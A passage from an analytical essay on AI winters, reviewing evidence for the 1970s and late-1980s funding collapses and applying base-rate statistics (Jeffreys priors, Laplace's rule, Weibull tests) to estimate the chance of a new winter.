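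Haigh can accept all of this, because the witnesses came from the laboratories he says were hit. The podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with him describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, but no crisis for most working researchers. The disagreement is over whether to count people or dollars. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. If so, a deep cut at three laboratories could have halved the world's AI funding while the number of people interested in AI tripled, since joining SIGART took only a subscription.

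That concentration of money also weakens the British evidence. If ARPA supplied more than half of the world's total, all other funding could have disappeared without reaching the 50% threshold in the working definition. Whether the 1970s meet the definition therefore depends almost entirely on DARPA's cuts. If its share was 60% and other funding stayed constant, DARPA would have had to cut its AI spending by five-sixths.

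Nilsson's account of the 1970s seems to conflict with the standard one. He had good reason to remember a winter, since ARPA's funding for the robot project at his own institute, SRI, had ended. Yet he wrote that the promise of important applications "sustained overall funding levels from both government and industry" through the 1970s. This evidence is weaker than it looks because he does not specify whether he adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 86% between 1973 and 1980, so a budget that stayed level in dollars would have lost 46% of its purchasing power.

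On balance, Britain had an AI winter in the 1970s, as did a few American laboratories, but the American field as a whole probably did not. No published figures show that total funding fell by half, and none rule it out. The 1970s therefore count as a winter by convention, but not if the definition requires evidence of a general collapse.

### The late 1980s

The collapse that began around 1987 was different because it reached companies, government programmes and conferences within a few years of one another. The number of people and the amount of money both fell, so the decline is visible by either measure.

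The makers of Lisp machines were the first to fail. Phillips puts their market at $200 million in 1986, with 58% going to Symbolics, which researchers from MIT's AI laboratory had helped to start. Lisp Machines Inc., its oldest rival, had 13% and filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Phillips writes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. The price of Symbolics' machines had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and the company was laying off staff. Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989, and Texas Instruments dropped its machines in 1991. Symbolics briefly returned to profit but filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993.

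In Phillips's figures, the market was worth less than $250 million and almost entirely disappeared over about six years. Popular accounts often describe an industry worth half a billion dollars vanishing in a single year.

Expert-system companies also struggled, though fewer of them failed than the usual story suggests. Palladian, which sold business-planning software, had raised more than $20 million in venture capital and was earning $1 million to $2 million a year when its president resigned in August 1987. It closed in May 1989. Its manufacturing planner cost $136,000 a copy in 1987, and by 1990 its new owner was selling a version for $4,000. But of the 13 AI companies whose fates Phillips lists, only three had gone bankrupt and disappeared or sold their assets by 1999. The other ten survived in some form, a few of them inside larger firms.

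The four leading expert-system firms all outlasted the conventional end of the winter. Senator reports that Carnegie Group and Inference were bought in 1998 and 1999, that Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, and that IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. The firms lost the boom market and moved into consulting, customer service and business software, and most stopped calling the product AI. Phillips's title comes from a joke of the time that nobody would call a program AI once it succeeded.

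Government funding also fell. DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle in late 1987, cancelled new AI spending under the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1988, and moved computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* attributes part of the decline to the Reagan administration's budget cuts, so disappointment with AI was not the only cause. Japan's Fifth Generation project reached its planned end in the early 1990s without meeting its original goals.

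The best single measure of the fall is attendance at the main American AI conference, which by 1993 was 74% below its 1986 peak of 5,334. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, a report in the association's magazine, puts the peak at about 5,100, which makes the fall 73%. It also reports 110 exhibitors on 80,000 square feet of floor. Salespeople and corporate visitors presumably made up a good part of the later drop, but their absence also reflects a fall in interest.

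The collapse was uneven across countries and institutions. South Korea's AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the collapse was mainly American and British, though Japan also retreated. Universities held up better than companies. The Communications of the ACM column finds no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which hurt doctoral students and postdocs most.

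The late-1980s winter could have begun as early as 1986, when conference attendance peaked and Lisp Machines Inc. was already heading for bankruptcy. It could also have begun as late as 1989, since Russell and Norvig describe the AI industry as still growing to billions of dollars in 1988, and Phillips writes that the press had begun to declare an "AI Winter" by the end of the decade. The conventional date, 1987, falls between the two and coincides with the first bankruptcy and DARPA's change of course.

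The end is far less certain. People in the field did not notice the winter ending in 1993. *Whither AI*, a later reflection on 1993–95 in the association's magazine, describes continuing concern about a winter in those years. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the association's 1994 conference, found few surviving vendors of AI tools and was inconclusive about whether a spring had begun. Combined attendance at AI conferences kept falling until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In the Ngram data, mentions of AI were still declining in 2010, at less than a third of their peak. No AI researcher won a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010. Haigh therefore calls the winter "a two-decade slump". A forecaster who accepts that description has far fewer years left in which a new winter could have begun.

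### The 2000–2002 crash and the 2022 dip

The crash in technology shares from 2000 to 2002 should not be counted as a separate AI winter. A new winter needs a boom before it, and AI had not had one since the 1980s. Conference attendance had already reached its lowest point around 1999. Products of AI research from those years, such as speech recognition for home computers and robot vacuum cleaners, rarely depended on being called AI. The crash does not mark a new winter whether one dates the end of the earlier winter to 1993, which leaves no AI boom between the two events, or to the 2010s, which puts the crash inside that winter.

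The case for 2022 is stronger because there is a measured fall in corporate AI investment after 2021. The fall does not meet the working definition, but after inflation it is borderline under the 50% test that Grunewald uses in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*. He counts two past winters at their traditional dates and applies the test only to the future. A forecaster predicting such falls should apply the same test to the past. They would then have to consider 2022 seriously, but would find no investment series that confirms 1974 or 1987.

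### Three ways to count

A strict count includes only the late 1980s, because it requires evidence that money, companies and participation all fell sharply across the field. The standard count also includes the 1970s, which is reasonable if one trusts the researchers' testimony or thinks a decline in Britain alone is enough to count as a winter.

An inclusive count of three also includes machine translation in 1966, because its sponsors stopped funding the subject altogether. A count of four adds 2022. Both counts exclude neural networks, because they lost mostly to a rival approach within AI and nobody has identified a funding cut that dates their decline. A forecaster who counts every subfield collapse would have to include them, for a total of five, and would then have to predict subfield collapses too.

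The onset years below are the ones to use in calculating a rate. The ranges show how far they could move.

| Episode | Onset used | Onset range | End range | Strict | Standard | Inclusive (three) | Inclusive (four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, United States | 1966 | 1966 | 1976–1986 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neural networks | 1969 | 1969–early 1970s | 1986–2010s | No | No | No | No |
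| 1970s cuts, Britain and United States | 1974 | 1973–1978 | 1980–1983 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late-1980s collapse | 1987 | 1986–1989 | 1993–early 2010s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology crash | 2000 | 2000 | 2002 | No | No | No | No |
| Investment dip | 2022 | 2022 | 2024–2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Number of winters** | | | | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

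## Turning the count into a probability

The standard count is two onsets, in 1974 and 1987. If AI began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field took its name, a winter could have started in any of 70 years. Two onsets in 70 years is a yearly rate of 2.9%, or one winter every 35 years on average. To turn that rate into the chance of a winter in the next five years, a forecaster must also assume something about how onsets are spread over time.

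### A constant yearly rate

The simplest assumption is that onsets follow a Poisson process, in which events happen at a fixed average rate and an event in one year does not change the chance of another in any later year.

To turn a yearly rate r into a probability, divide the next t years into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rt/n of containing an onset, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), which is the number e raised to the power −rt. The chance of at least one onset is the remainder:

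P(at least one onset in t years) = 1 − exp(−rt)

With r = 2/70, the chance is 2.8% over one year, 8% over three and 13% over five. Multiplying the annual rate of 2.9% by five gives 14%, which is slightly too high because it counts a five-year period with two onsets twice.

The rate may not be constant. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how a new technology spreads through a network of users and suppliers. In this model, market growth makes the booms and busts larger and the system more fragile with each cycle. If AI behaves this way, the rate is higher now than its average since 1956. Fenollosa argues that today's models would stay useful even if progress stopped, which suggests a lower rate. Two events are too few to measure a trend in the rate, so most forecasters would start with a constant rate and separately test whether the time since the last winter matters.

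### Why two cases need a prior

Two events are also weak evidence about the rate. If the true rate were 2.9% a year, the chance of exactly two onsets in 70 years would be 27%. At 1% it would be 12%, and at 6% it would be 13%. The record therefore fits a rate of 2.9% only about twice as well as it fits 1% or 6%. But the chance of a winter within five years is 5% at the 1% rate and 26% at the 6% rate.

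Dividing the number of winters by the number of years gives a rate of zero if there have been no winters, which wrongly implies that one cannot happen. A forecaster who did this at the start of 1973 would have counted no winters in 17 years and ruled one out, but a winter began in Britain that year or the next.

A Bayesian forecaster avoids this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updating it with the count. The Jeffreys prior, which gives each rate r a weight proportional to 1/√r, is a common choice for someone with no earlier information. The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed it so that the forecast is the same however the forecaster describes the unknown quantity, for example as a yearly rate or as an average wait between winters.

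For k onsets in T exposure years, the calculation has three steps:

1. At a given rate r, the chance of seeing k onsets in T years is proportional to r^k × exp(−rT).
2. Multiplying by the prior gives r^(k−0.5) × exp(−rT). This is the shape of a gamma distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is after the count. Its mean is (k + 0.5)/T.
3. At rate r, the chance of no onset in the next t years is exp(−rt). Averaging that over the gamma distribution gives (T/(T + t))^(k+0.5).

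The chance of at least one onset in the next t years is therefore:

P = 1 − (T/(T + t))^(k+0.5)

With two onsets in 70 years, this gives a 3.5% chance of a winter within one year, 10% within three and 16% within five. The mean rate is now 2.5/70, or 3.6% a year, as if the record contained an extra half a winter, which raises the five-year figure from 13% to 16%. In 1973 the same formula would have given a 12% chance of a winter within five years.

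Other priors add a different amount to the count. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, start with a prior proportional to 1/r, which adds nothing. That prior fails when the count is zero, so they add one whole "virtual" event and recommend the exponent k + 1 when the forecaster has fixed the period in advance. For AI winters, the five-year probability is 13% with nothing added, 16% with half an event added and 19% with a whole event added.

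The choice of prior matters less as cases accumulate. Sevilla and Erdil use two methods to estimate the chance of a Chilean earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the seven and a half years before 2030. With only the last three earthquakes, their 1/r prior gives 62% and the traditional method gives 76%. With 14 earthquakes, going back to 1906, the figures are 56% and about 60%. There have been only two AI winters, fewer cases than in either earthquake sample.

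*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such priors usually make rare events look too likely because they leave out what people knew before the count began. This also applies to the Jeffreys prior, which has a modest effect with two onsets but a larger one with only one. A forecaster who counts only the late 1980s onset gets 7% over five years from simple division and 10% from the Jeffreys formula, so nearly a third of the 10% comes from the prior.

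Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with equipment that has failed once or twice, or never. The American nuclear regulator commissioned a book on such problems, the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2003) by Atwood, LaChance and colleagues. Engineers can often add records from similar equipment at other plants, but a forecaster of AI winters has no second history of AI to use.

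### What so wide an interval allows

With two onsets in 70 years, the gamma distribution also gives a 95% interval for the yearly rate of about 0.6% to 9.2%, or from one winter every 170 years to one every 11. The chance of a winter within five years is 3% at the bottom of that range and 37% at the top.

This does rule out some claims. Dixon describes a failed surge "roughly every decade", which implies a yearly rate of about 10% if each failure was a winter. On the standard count, there is less than a 2% chance that the rate is that high. The record also doesn't support expecting a winter almost every time markets dip.

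We cannot tell from the count whether the chance of a winter within five years is remote or one in three, because both are inside the interval. The values in the interval are not equally plausible, however. Half of the probability lies between 9% and 21%, so 3% and 37% are both extreme readings of the evidence.

Someone who accepts the model and has no other information should bet as if the chance were 16%, despite the wide interval, because the formula has already averaged over every possible rate. The interval's width matters when new evidence arrives, because an estimate based on two cases should change easily. Ten more years without a winter would lower the five-year figure only to 14%, but one new onset next year would raise it to 21%. Evidence from similar booms could change it more than either.

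The interval also covers only the uncertainty that comes from having few cases. It assumes that the count is right, that 1956 is the right start and that the rate is constant. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true range is wider.

Applying the formula to earlier dates shows that it gives little warning. In January 1987, after one winter in 31 years, it would have given a 20% chance of another within five years, and one began that year. In 1993, after two winters in 37 years, it would have given 27%, but by the standard count no winter has begun since. The estimate was at its highest just as the field's longest stretch without a new winter was starting. This doesn't prove the formula wrong, since events with a 27% chance usually don't happen. But a constant-rate estimate rises after a winter and falls slowly during a boom, so it can't be expected to signal that a boom is about to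 end.

### What each choice does to the five-year figure

The table applies the Jeffreys formula to the counts already established, using three measures of exposure. The last column gives the 95% interval for the five-year chance.

| Choice | Onsets | Exposure years | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 5-year interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard count, all years | 2 | 70 | 3.5% | 10% | 16% | 3–37% |
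| Strict count | 1 | 70 | 2.1% | 6% | 10% | 1–28% |
| Inclusive count of three | 3 | 70 | 4.8% | 14% | 21% | 6–44% |
| Inclusive count of four | 4 | 70 | 6.2% | 17% | 27% | 9–49% |
| Standard count, without winter years | 2 | 58 | 4.2% | 12% | 19% | 4–42% |
| Standard count, boom years only | 2 | 39 | 6.1% | 17% | 26% | 5–56% |

Each extra winter in the count adds five or six percentage points to the five-year figure. The rows also give the chance of slightly different kinds of event. A count of four winters includes the collapse of machine translation and the dip of 2022, so its 27% is the chance of another event that could be as mild or as narrow as those. It should not be reported as the chance that AI will collapse.

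The standard count assumes that a winter could have begun in any year since 1956, but a new winter cannot begin while one is already under way. Removing the 12 years of 1974–80 and 1987–93 leaves 58 exposure years and raises the figure to 19%. This correction is hard to dispute if one accepts those dates, because the forecast is also for a time when no winter has been established.

Counting only boom years narrows the exposure further. A winter needs a boom before it, so one could hardly have begun in 1996. That leaves 39 years of exposure (1956–74, 1980–87 and 2012–26) and a five-year chance of 26%. This count best matches the present situation, since AI was clearly in a boom until at least October 2026. However, historians date booms with hindsight, and a forecaster who dated the latest boom from after 2012 would get a higher figure from the same two winters.

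Once a forecaster removes winter years, the estimate also depends on when the winters began and ended. The 70-year calculation uses only the number of onsets, so moving the first from 1974 to 1978 changes nothing. Haigh's "two-decade slump" is the clearest example of how end dates matter. If the second winter lasted from 1987 until 2012, removing both winters leaves 39 years, the same as counting booms. But Haigh also rejects the winter of the 1970s. Accepting both revisions leaves one onset in 45 years, which gives 15%, close to the original estimate.

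The starting year makes less difference. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* also counts from 1956 when it applies a similar method to estimate when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas. For winters, counting from 1950 gives a 15% chance over five years, and counting from 1966 gives 18%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends averaging the results from several plausible starting years, but here the average would still be close to 16%.

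All six rows treat autumn 2026 as free of winter, which nobody could know in early December. One way to allow for this is to stop counting quiet years at the end of September 2026 and start the forecast there. The chance of an onset between then and December 2031 is just under 17%, compared with 16% for the five years from December. The adjustment is small because the formula doesn't include the drop in AI shares. A forecaster who thinks the drop is a warning has to adjust for it separately.

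Taking every choice in the same direction widens the range to between 10%, from one onset in 70 years, and 42%, from four onsets in 39 boom years. Open Philanthropy's report on the chance of AGI by 2036 used a related method and had the same problem. Its central estimate was about 8%, but choices its author found plausible gave 1% to 18%, because deciding which past cases are relevant required "highly subjective judgments". For AI winters, removing the winter years seems the most defensible adjustment, and the boom-year figure is a reasonable upper estimate for someone who accepts the standard count. That puts the five-year chance at roughly 19% to 26% before considering other evidence.

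### Counting booms instead of years

A forecaster can also ask what share of AI booms ended in a winter. The standard chronology has two completed booms, 1956–74 and 1980–87, and a winter followed each. The raw share would therefore put the chance of a winter after the present boom at 100%, but two is far too few cases to support that estimate.

The traditional remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If an outcome has occurred in S of N trials, its estimated chance in the next trial is (S + 1)/(N + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure. If a winter counts as a success, two winters in two trials give an estimate of 3/4, or 75%.

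The result is far higher than 16% or even 26%, but it is the chance that the present boom ends in a winter at any time, whether in 2027 or 2060. The Jeffreys formula also reaches 75% over a long enough period, which is about 52 years with 70 exposure years and about 29 years with 39 boom years.

The two methods also make different assumptions about the long run. A constant yearly rate above zero means a winter will eventually come, while the boom calculation leaves a 25% chance that this boom never ends in one, perhaps because AI settles into an ordinary industry with slow growth. The 14 years that the present boom has lasted without a winter lower the yearly rate but don't affect the 75%, because an unfinished boom doesn't yet count as a trial.

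The share of booms that end in a winter is most useful to someone endowing a research institute meant to last for decades, because whether funding will run out at some point matters more to the institute than the exact year. Turning the 75% into a chance for the next three years would require knowing how long booms last. The two completed booms lasted 18 and 7 years, and the present one has already lasted longer than 7. These are too few booms to estimate a reliable distribution of lengths.

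Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want to know the chance of one in the next ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 33%, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. For AI winters, the rule gives 19% over the next five years with years as trials, and 75% for the whole boom with booms as trials. Most of that gap comes from the different questions, but the 75% also depends heavily on the one imaginary winter and one imaginary escape that the rule adds to just two real cases.

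A forecaster who thought before 1956 that a new field's boom had a 20% chance of ending in a winter, and gave that view the same weight as Laplace's two imaginary cases, would now estimate 60%. The Jeffreys version of the calculation gives 83%. The count is also uncertain. If the 1970s were not a winter, there may have been a single boom from 1956 to 1987 that ended in one, and Laplace's rule then gives 67%. Or the first boom may have cooled without a winter, so that one boom in two ended in one, and the rule gives 50%.

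### The trouble with completed booms

A more serious problem is that people tend to identify a boom by the bust that followed it. If AI had grown steadily through the 1970s and beyond, historians would probably describe the years before 1974 as early growth rather than a boom. A list made this way contains only booms that ended in winters, so the share that did will always be 100%.

Sevilla and Erdil explain that a forecaster who starts the clock at the first recorded event, such as the earliest known pandemic of a certain size, should leave that event out of the count. The period is certain to contain it, so it gives no evidence of how common such events are. For AI winters, starting the clock in 1974 means dropping the first winter, and their recommended formula then gives a 17% chance of another winter within five years. The correction barely changes the estimate because the second winter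 and the quiet years since still count.

How the cases were selected matters a great deal for booms. If a boom is on the list only because a winter followed, neither of the two cases is useful for forecasting. Laplace's rule then gives 50%, its value before any data, which *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* criticises as usually much too high for an event nobody has yet seen. The 75% would combine a selection effect with an arbitrary starting point.

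The remedy is to define a boom by its rise alone, for example as several years in which funding at least doubles, and only then look at how each one ended. This adds the investment boom that peaked in 2021. The fall after it does not meet the working definition of a winter, so two of three booms ended in a winter and Laplace's rule gives 60%. But this count treats 2012–21 and the years since ChatGPT as separate booms, whereas the boom-year calculation treated them as one. A forecaster has to choose one reading and use it throughout.

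Looking within AI for more booms that ended gently runs into the same difficulty. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* offers self-driving cars as an example. Grunewald wrote in 2023 that expectations had clearly gone unmet and public interest had declined, yet companies in the field had raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average of the previous decade. He admitted that he had not found good data. Investment then fell and did not pass its 2021 level until 2026, so it is unclear whether self-driving cars belong with the winters or the escapes. Adding one subfield would also mean adding the others, including machine translation, whose boom ended in a collapse.

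This bias is much smaller in the yearly calculation, because the denominator includes quiet years whether or not anyone considers them part of a boom. Restricting the exposure to boom years brings some of the bias back. A year in the 1990s when funding rose modestly and nothing went wrong is evidence that winters are rare, but the 39-year version leaves it out.

### Published attempts

Few people who write about the chance of another winter do this arithmetic. Even Sebastian Schuchmann's "Probability of an Approaching AI Winter", an August 2019 essay reprinted in Salem Press' *Seasons of AI*, contains no probability. Schuchmann identifies three things both winters had in common: inflated promises, funding cuts and technical limits. He then asks how far each was present in 2019, and concludes that funding looked stable but that technical limits together with very high expectations "may" lead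 to another winter.

Schuchmann looked for conditions the winters shared but didn't check whether they were also present in years when no winter followed, a gap that a count would have exposed. High expectations and technical limits have been present for most of AI's history, so finding them in 2019 tells us little about whether a winter was near. Listing funding cuts among the causes is also odd, since they are part of what "winter" means. Stable funding showed only that a winter hadn't begun, which doesn't rule out one coming later.

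Some of the essay's evidence about the technology itself was soon out of date. Schuchmann repeated an argument by François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, that a deep learning system could never learn to write programs from descriptions, even with unlimited examples, but systems built on deep learning were doing so within a few years. Other parts held up better. Schuchmann noted that large companies were already spending more on AI than the entire industry had been worth in the 1980s and had built it into their products, which made the field less dependent on governments. He also recognised that the "hype cycle", a popular diagram in which excitement peaks and then collapses, has no firm scientific basis and takes very different shapes for different technologies.

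In August 2019, the Jeffreys formula would have given a 17% chance of a winter starting within five years, based on two onsets in 63 years. No winter began in that period under the working definition. Readers can at least check a stated probability against later events, but an inside view as cautious as Schuchmann's would have fit either outcome.

In March 2023, Grunewald put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%. He based this on how useful and profitable AI systems were likely to be, and did not calculate a base rate. Two onsets in 67 years would have given about 22% over the following seven years. If anything, the comparable figure should be higher, because his 50% test has no minimum length and so could include shorter episodes.

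Grunewald's 5% corresponds to a yearly rate of about 0.7%, which is roughly a quarter of the historical average and near the bottom of the 95% interval, but still inside it. Two past winters are too few to rule out his estimate, so anyone who disagrees with it has to dispute his reasons for thinking this boom is safer than earlier ones.

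## Testing whether winters come at regular intervals

If the chance of a winter starting is the same every year, a winter is no more likely 39 years after the last one than five years after it. Many writers on the history of AI believe instead that booms and busts repeat on a schedule. If they are right, a forecaster needs to know when the last winter began as well as how many there have been.

### The lengths people claim

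Writers who see a cycle in AI's history disagree about its length, with estimates ranging from five to thirty years. In Macmillan's *The Roots of Artificial Intelligence*, an excerpt from her 2019 book, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that new ideas bring optimism, hype and money, then the promised breakthroughs fail to arrive and the money dries up, "in cycles of five to ten years". Dixon, in Mind Matters, gives a decade. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, finds a pattern returning "almost to the clock" every thirty years since 1958.

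Between 7 and 14 of Mitchell's cycles would fit in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop. She writes that the cycles occurred "to various degrees", so most of them must have been much milder than a winter.

Chauvet's cycle is about arguments over AI, and funding plays little part in it. In the late 1950s, a program called Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the claims that researchers based on such successes. In 1988 Dreyfus again criticised symbolic AI, while Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the revived work on neural networks. Chauvet saw a third round of criticism starting in 2018. But the date of the first round is uncertain. By Chauvet's own account, Dreyfus began in the early 1960s, and Minsky and Papert's book against perceptrons came out in 1969, so the gap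 before 1988 was closer to 19 to 27 years than to 30. AI also did not stagnate after 2018, since corporate investment in it more than quadrupled by 2021.

### Thirteen years from 1974

The standard chronology gives yet another length, 13 years, because its two winters began in 1974 and 1987. A single interval cannot show that winters come regularly, because there is no other to compare it with.

Repeating the 13-year interval gives winters in 2000, 2013 and 2026. AI shares fell steeply in October 2026, but the rule had already failed for the first two dates. Technology shares crashed in 2000, but AI had not been booming. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) describes the field as progressing behind the scenes from 1997 to 2000, with no new multimillion programmes. In 2013 AI was on the rise, a year after the advance in computer vision that Senator credits with making today's systems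 possible. Applied backwards, the rule also gives a winter in 1961, when the field's founders were setting up well-funded laboratories.

The match with 2026 is weak evidence even without those failures. If being one year out counts as a hit, a 13-year rule covers three years in every 13, so it would match 23% of years by luck. A forecaster can also choose the period, which makes a lucky match more likely. Three of the nine whole-number periods from 8 to 16 years (8, 10 and 13) lead to a date within a year of 2026 when counted from 1987.

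Someone could defend the rule by arguing that no winter came in 2000 or 2013 because a winter needs a boom before it. That is reasonable, but a rule that can skip two dates out of three no longer predicts when the next winter will come. The timing depends instead on the state of the boom.

### A test for risk that grows with time

A milder version of the claim deserves more attention. Winters might not keep to a date but still become more likely as the last one recedes. The usual tool for this is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts that wear out. It gives the yearly risk of an onset, t years after the previous one, as

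h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

The scale λ sets the typical length of an interval, in years. The shape k sets how the risk of a winter changes with time since the last one. When k is 1, the risk is the same every year, as in the constant-rate model. The risk grows over time when k is above 1 and shrinks when k is below 1. When k is very large, the intervals are nearly equal. With a k of 10, for example, their standard deviation is only about 12% of their average.

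The chance that an interval is still running after t years is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The record has three intervals to fit. AI went 18 years from Dartmouth to the first winter and 13 years from the first winter to the second, and it has now gone 39 years without a third. The last interval has no end date, but it still carries information, because a forecaster knows that it lasted at least 39 years. A finished interval therefore contributes the chance of no onset for t years followed by one, h(t) × S(t), and the unfinished interval contributes only the chance of lasting this long. The likelihood of the whole record is the product:

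L = h(18)S(18) × h(13)S(13) × S(39)

This product is largest when the shape is about 1.55 and the scale is 32 years. Taken at face value, this shape means the risk has been growing. The natural logarithm of the likelihood is −8.88 with this shape and −9.11 with a constant rate, so the record is about 1.26 times as probable under the best-fitting growing risk as under a constant one.

A gain of 0.23 in log-likelihood is very small. A model with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the same model without it, so statisticians require a minimum gain before they prefer it. The conventional 5% test requires a gain of 1.92, which would make the record nearly seven times as probable under the more flexible model. If the risk were constant, chance alone would produce a gain of 0.23 or more about half the time.

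The test is also too weak to show that the risk is constant. Every shape from about 0.3 to 3.9 has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the best fit. The chance of a winter in the next five years is 3% at the low end of that range and 68% at the high end. The best-fitting shape gives 24%, compared with 13% for a constant rate without a prior. If the true shape were 1.55, it would take about 15 completed intervals to have an even chance of rejecting a constant risk at the 5% level. At the fitted average of 29 years each, that is more than four centuries.

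The three past intervals are enough to rule out nearly regular timing. Under a shape parameter of 10, which represents such timing, they are more than 60,000 times less probable than under a constant rate, mainly because 39 years is so much longer than 18 or 13.

Leaving out the unfinished interval would reverse this result. With only the 18- and 13-year intervals, the best shape rises to about 7.4 and the gain to 2.8, which passes the test. Even so, an analyst running the test in 1987, just after the second onset, would have had only weak evidence that AI winters were regular. Under a constant rate, two intervals at least as similar as these occur 16% of the time. The threshold of 1.92 is an approximation for large samples and is far too easy to pass with two intervals.

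The choice of starting points matters less. Dropping the 18 years before 1974, because Dartmouth was not a winter, lowers the shape to 1.2 and the gain to 0.01. Timing each later interval from the end of the previous winter, in 1980 and 1993, gives intervals of 18 and 7 years and an unfinished one of 33, with a shape of 1.3 and a gain of 0.08.

### How the dates change the period

The supposed period depends heavily on the date chosen for the first winter. If that winter began with the American cuts of the late 1970s, the interval is 9 years instead of 13. Across all defensible dates for both winters, the interval ranges from 8 to 16 years.

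Counting the end of machine translation funding after the 1966 ALPAC report as a winter adds a second interval, but the two are unequal, at 8 and 13 years. MacWright (2018), who calls optimism about AI cyclical, places winters around 1966, 1969, 1974 and 1987, which gives intervals of 3, 5 and 13 years. For each list of winters, the table projects the next one by adding the average interval to 1987. It also repeats the Weibull test with Dartmouth as the start.

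| Onsets counted | Years between them | Later winters predicted | Best shape | Gain (1.92 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, 1987 | 13 | 2000, 2013, 2026 | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| 1973, 1987 | 14 | 2001, 2015, 2029 | 1.57 | 0.24 |
| 1978, 1987 | 9 | 1996, 2005, 2014, 2023, 2032 | 1.37 | 0.12 |
| 1966, 1974, 1987 | 8 and 13 | 1997–98, 2008, 2018–19, 2029 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| 1966, 1969, 1974, 1987 | 3, 5 and 13 | 1994, 2001, 2008, 2015, 2022, 2029 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

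Adding winters makes the record look less regular. On MacWright's dates, the shape parameter is just below 1, so the risk shrinks slightly with time, because the early episodes bunch together and a long quiet period follows. A 2014 copy of the encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* lists several smaller episodes between 1966 and 1975, which would make the record even more bunched. Repeating MacWright's average interval of 7 years does predict a winter in 2022, when AI investment dipped, but it also predicts winters in 1994, 2001, 2008 and 2015, when none occurred.

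### What might keep time

The record of AI winters is short, so a regular cycle would be easier to believe if a known mechanism explained it. The most popular explanation is that researchers promise a result within about ten years, and funders cut the money when the date passes without it.

The deadlines in three early predictions about AI are a poor guide to when winters come, since only one fell just before a winter. Mitchell recounts that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in the early 1960s to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. At about the same time, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any work a man could within twenty years, and soon afterwards Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved "within a generation". McCarthy's deadline came just before the winter of 1974. Simon's came in the early 1980s, as the expert-systems boom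 was gathering pace, and Minsky's would have come in the 1990s, when the second winter was already under way.

Missed deadlines are also too common to be useful for dating a winter. A study that 虎嗅网 republished lists 239 dated promises. About 10% of the 124 with a listed outcome came true on time, and the other 115 had presumably not fallen due. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, so the sample leans heavily towards him. The late successes took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised. The slowest on record may be Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 39. Its deadline passed in 1968 without a general collapse in funding.

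The mechanism fits the evidence better within a single subfield, such as self-driving cars. Ford said in 2016 that it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving company. Yearly investment in self-driving fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars. Interest rates also rose during this period, so the missed date may not have been the main cause of the decline.

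If deadlines do set the timing, the next winter depends on recent promises. Fortune's *What previous AI winters can tell investors and executives* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said human-level AI could arrive in 2026, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI to match people across all cognitive tasks in five to ten years. Those dates run from 2026 to 2035, so they point to no particular year. Fortune argues that a winter needs definitive evidence against the hype, which in the 1960s and 1970s came as a series of blows. Two of these were the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, both requested by dissatisfied sponsors, and sponsors do not become dissatisfied at regular intervals.

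Funding cycles could be more regular. Research programmes often run for five or ten years, as DARPA's five-year speech-understanding programme did, and venture capital funds commonly last about ten. Cuts would then come when a programme is up for renewal. This would produce a regular cycle for the whole field only if most funders renewed together or one funder dominated, as ARPA did in the 1960s. Neither is true now. Private funding rounds also come faster than they did. 动察Beating examined 759 gaps between successive funding rounds at the same company and found that the median fell from 13.0 months before 2025 to 7.9 months afterwards. None of its 300 shuffles of the years produced as sharp a break. If fundraising sets the length of the cycle, a period measured in the 1970s and 1980s should not apply to the 2020s.

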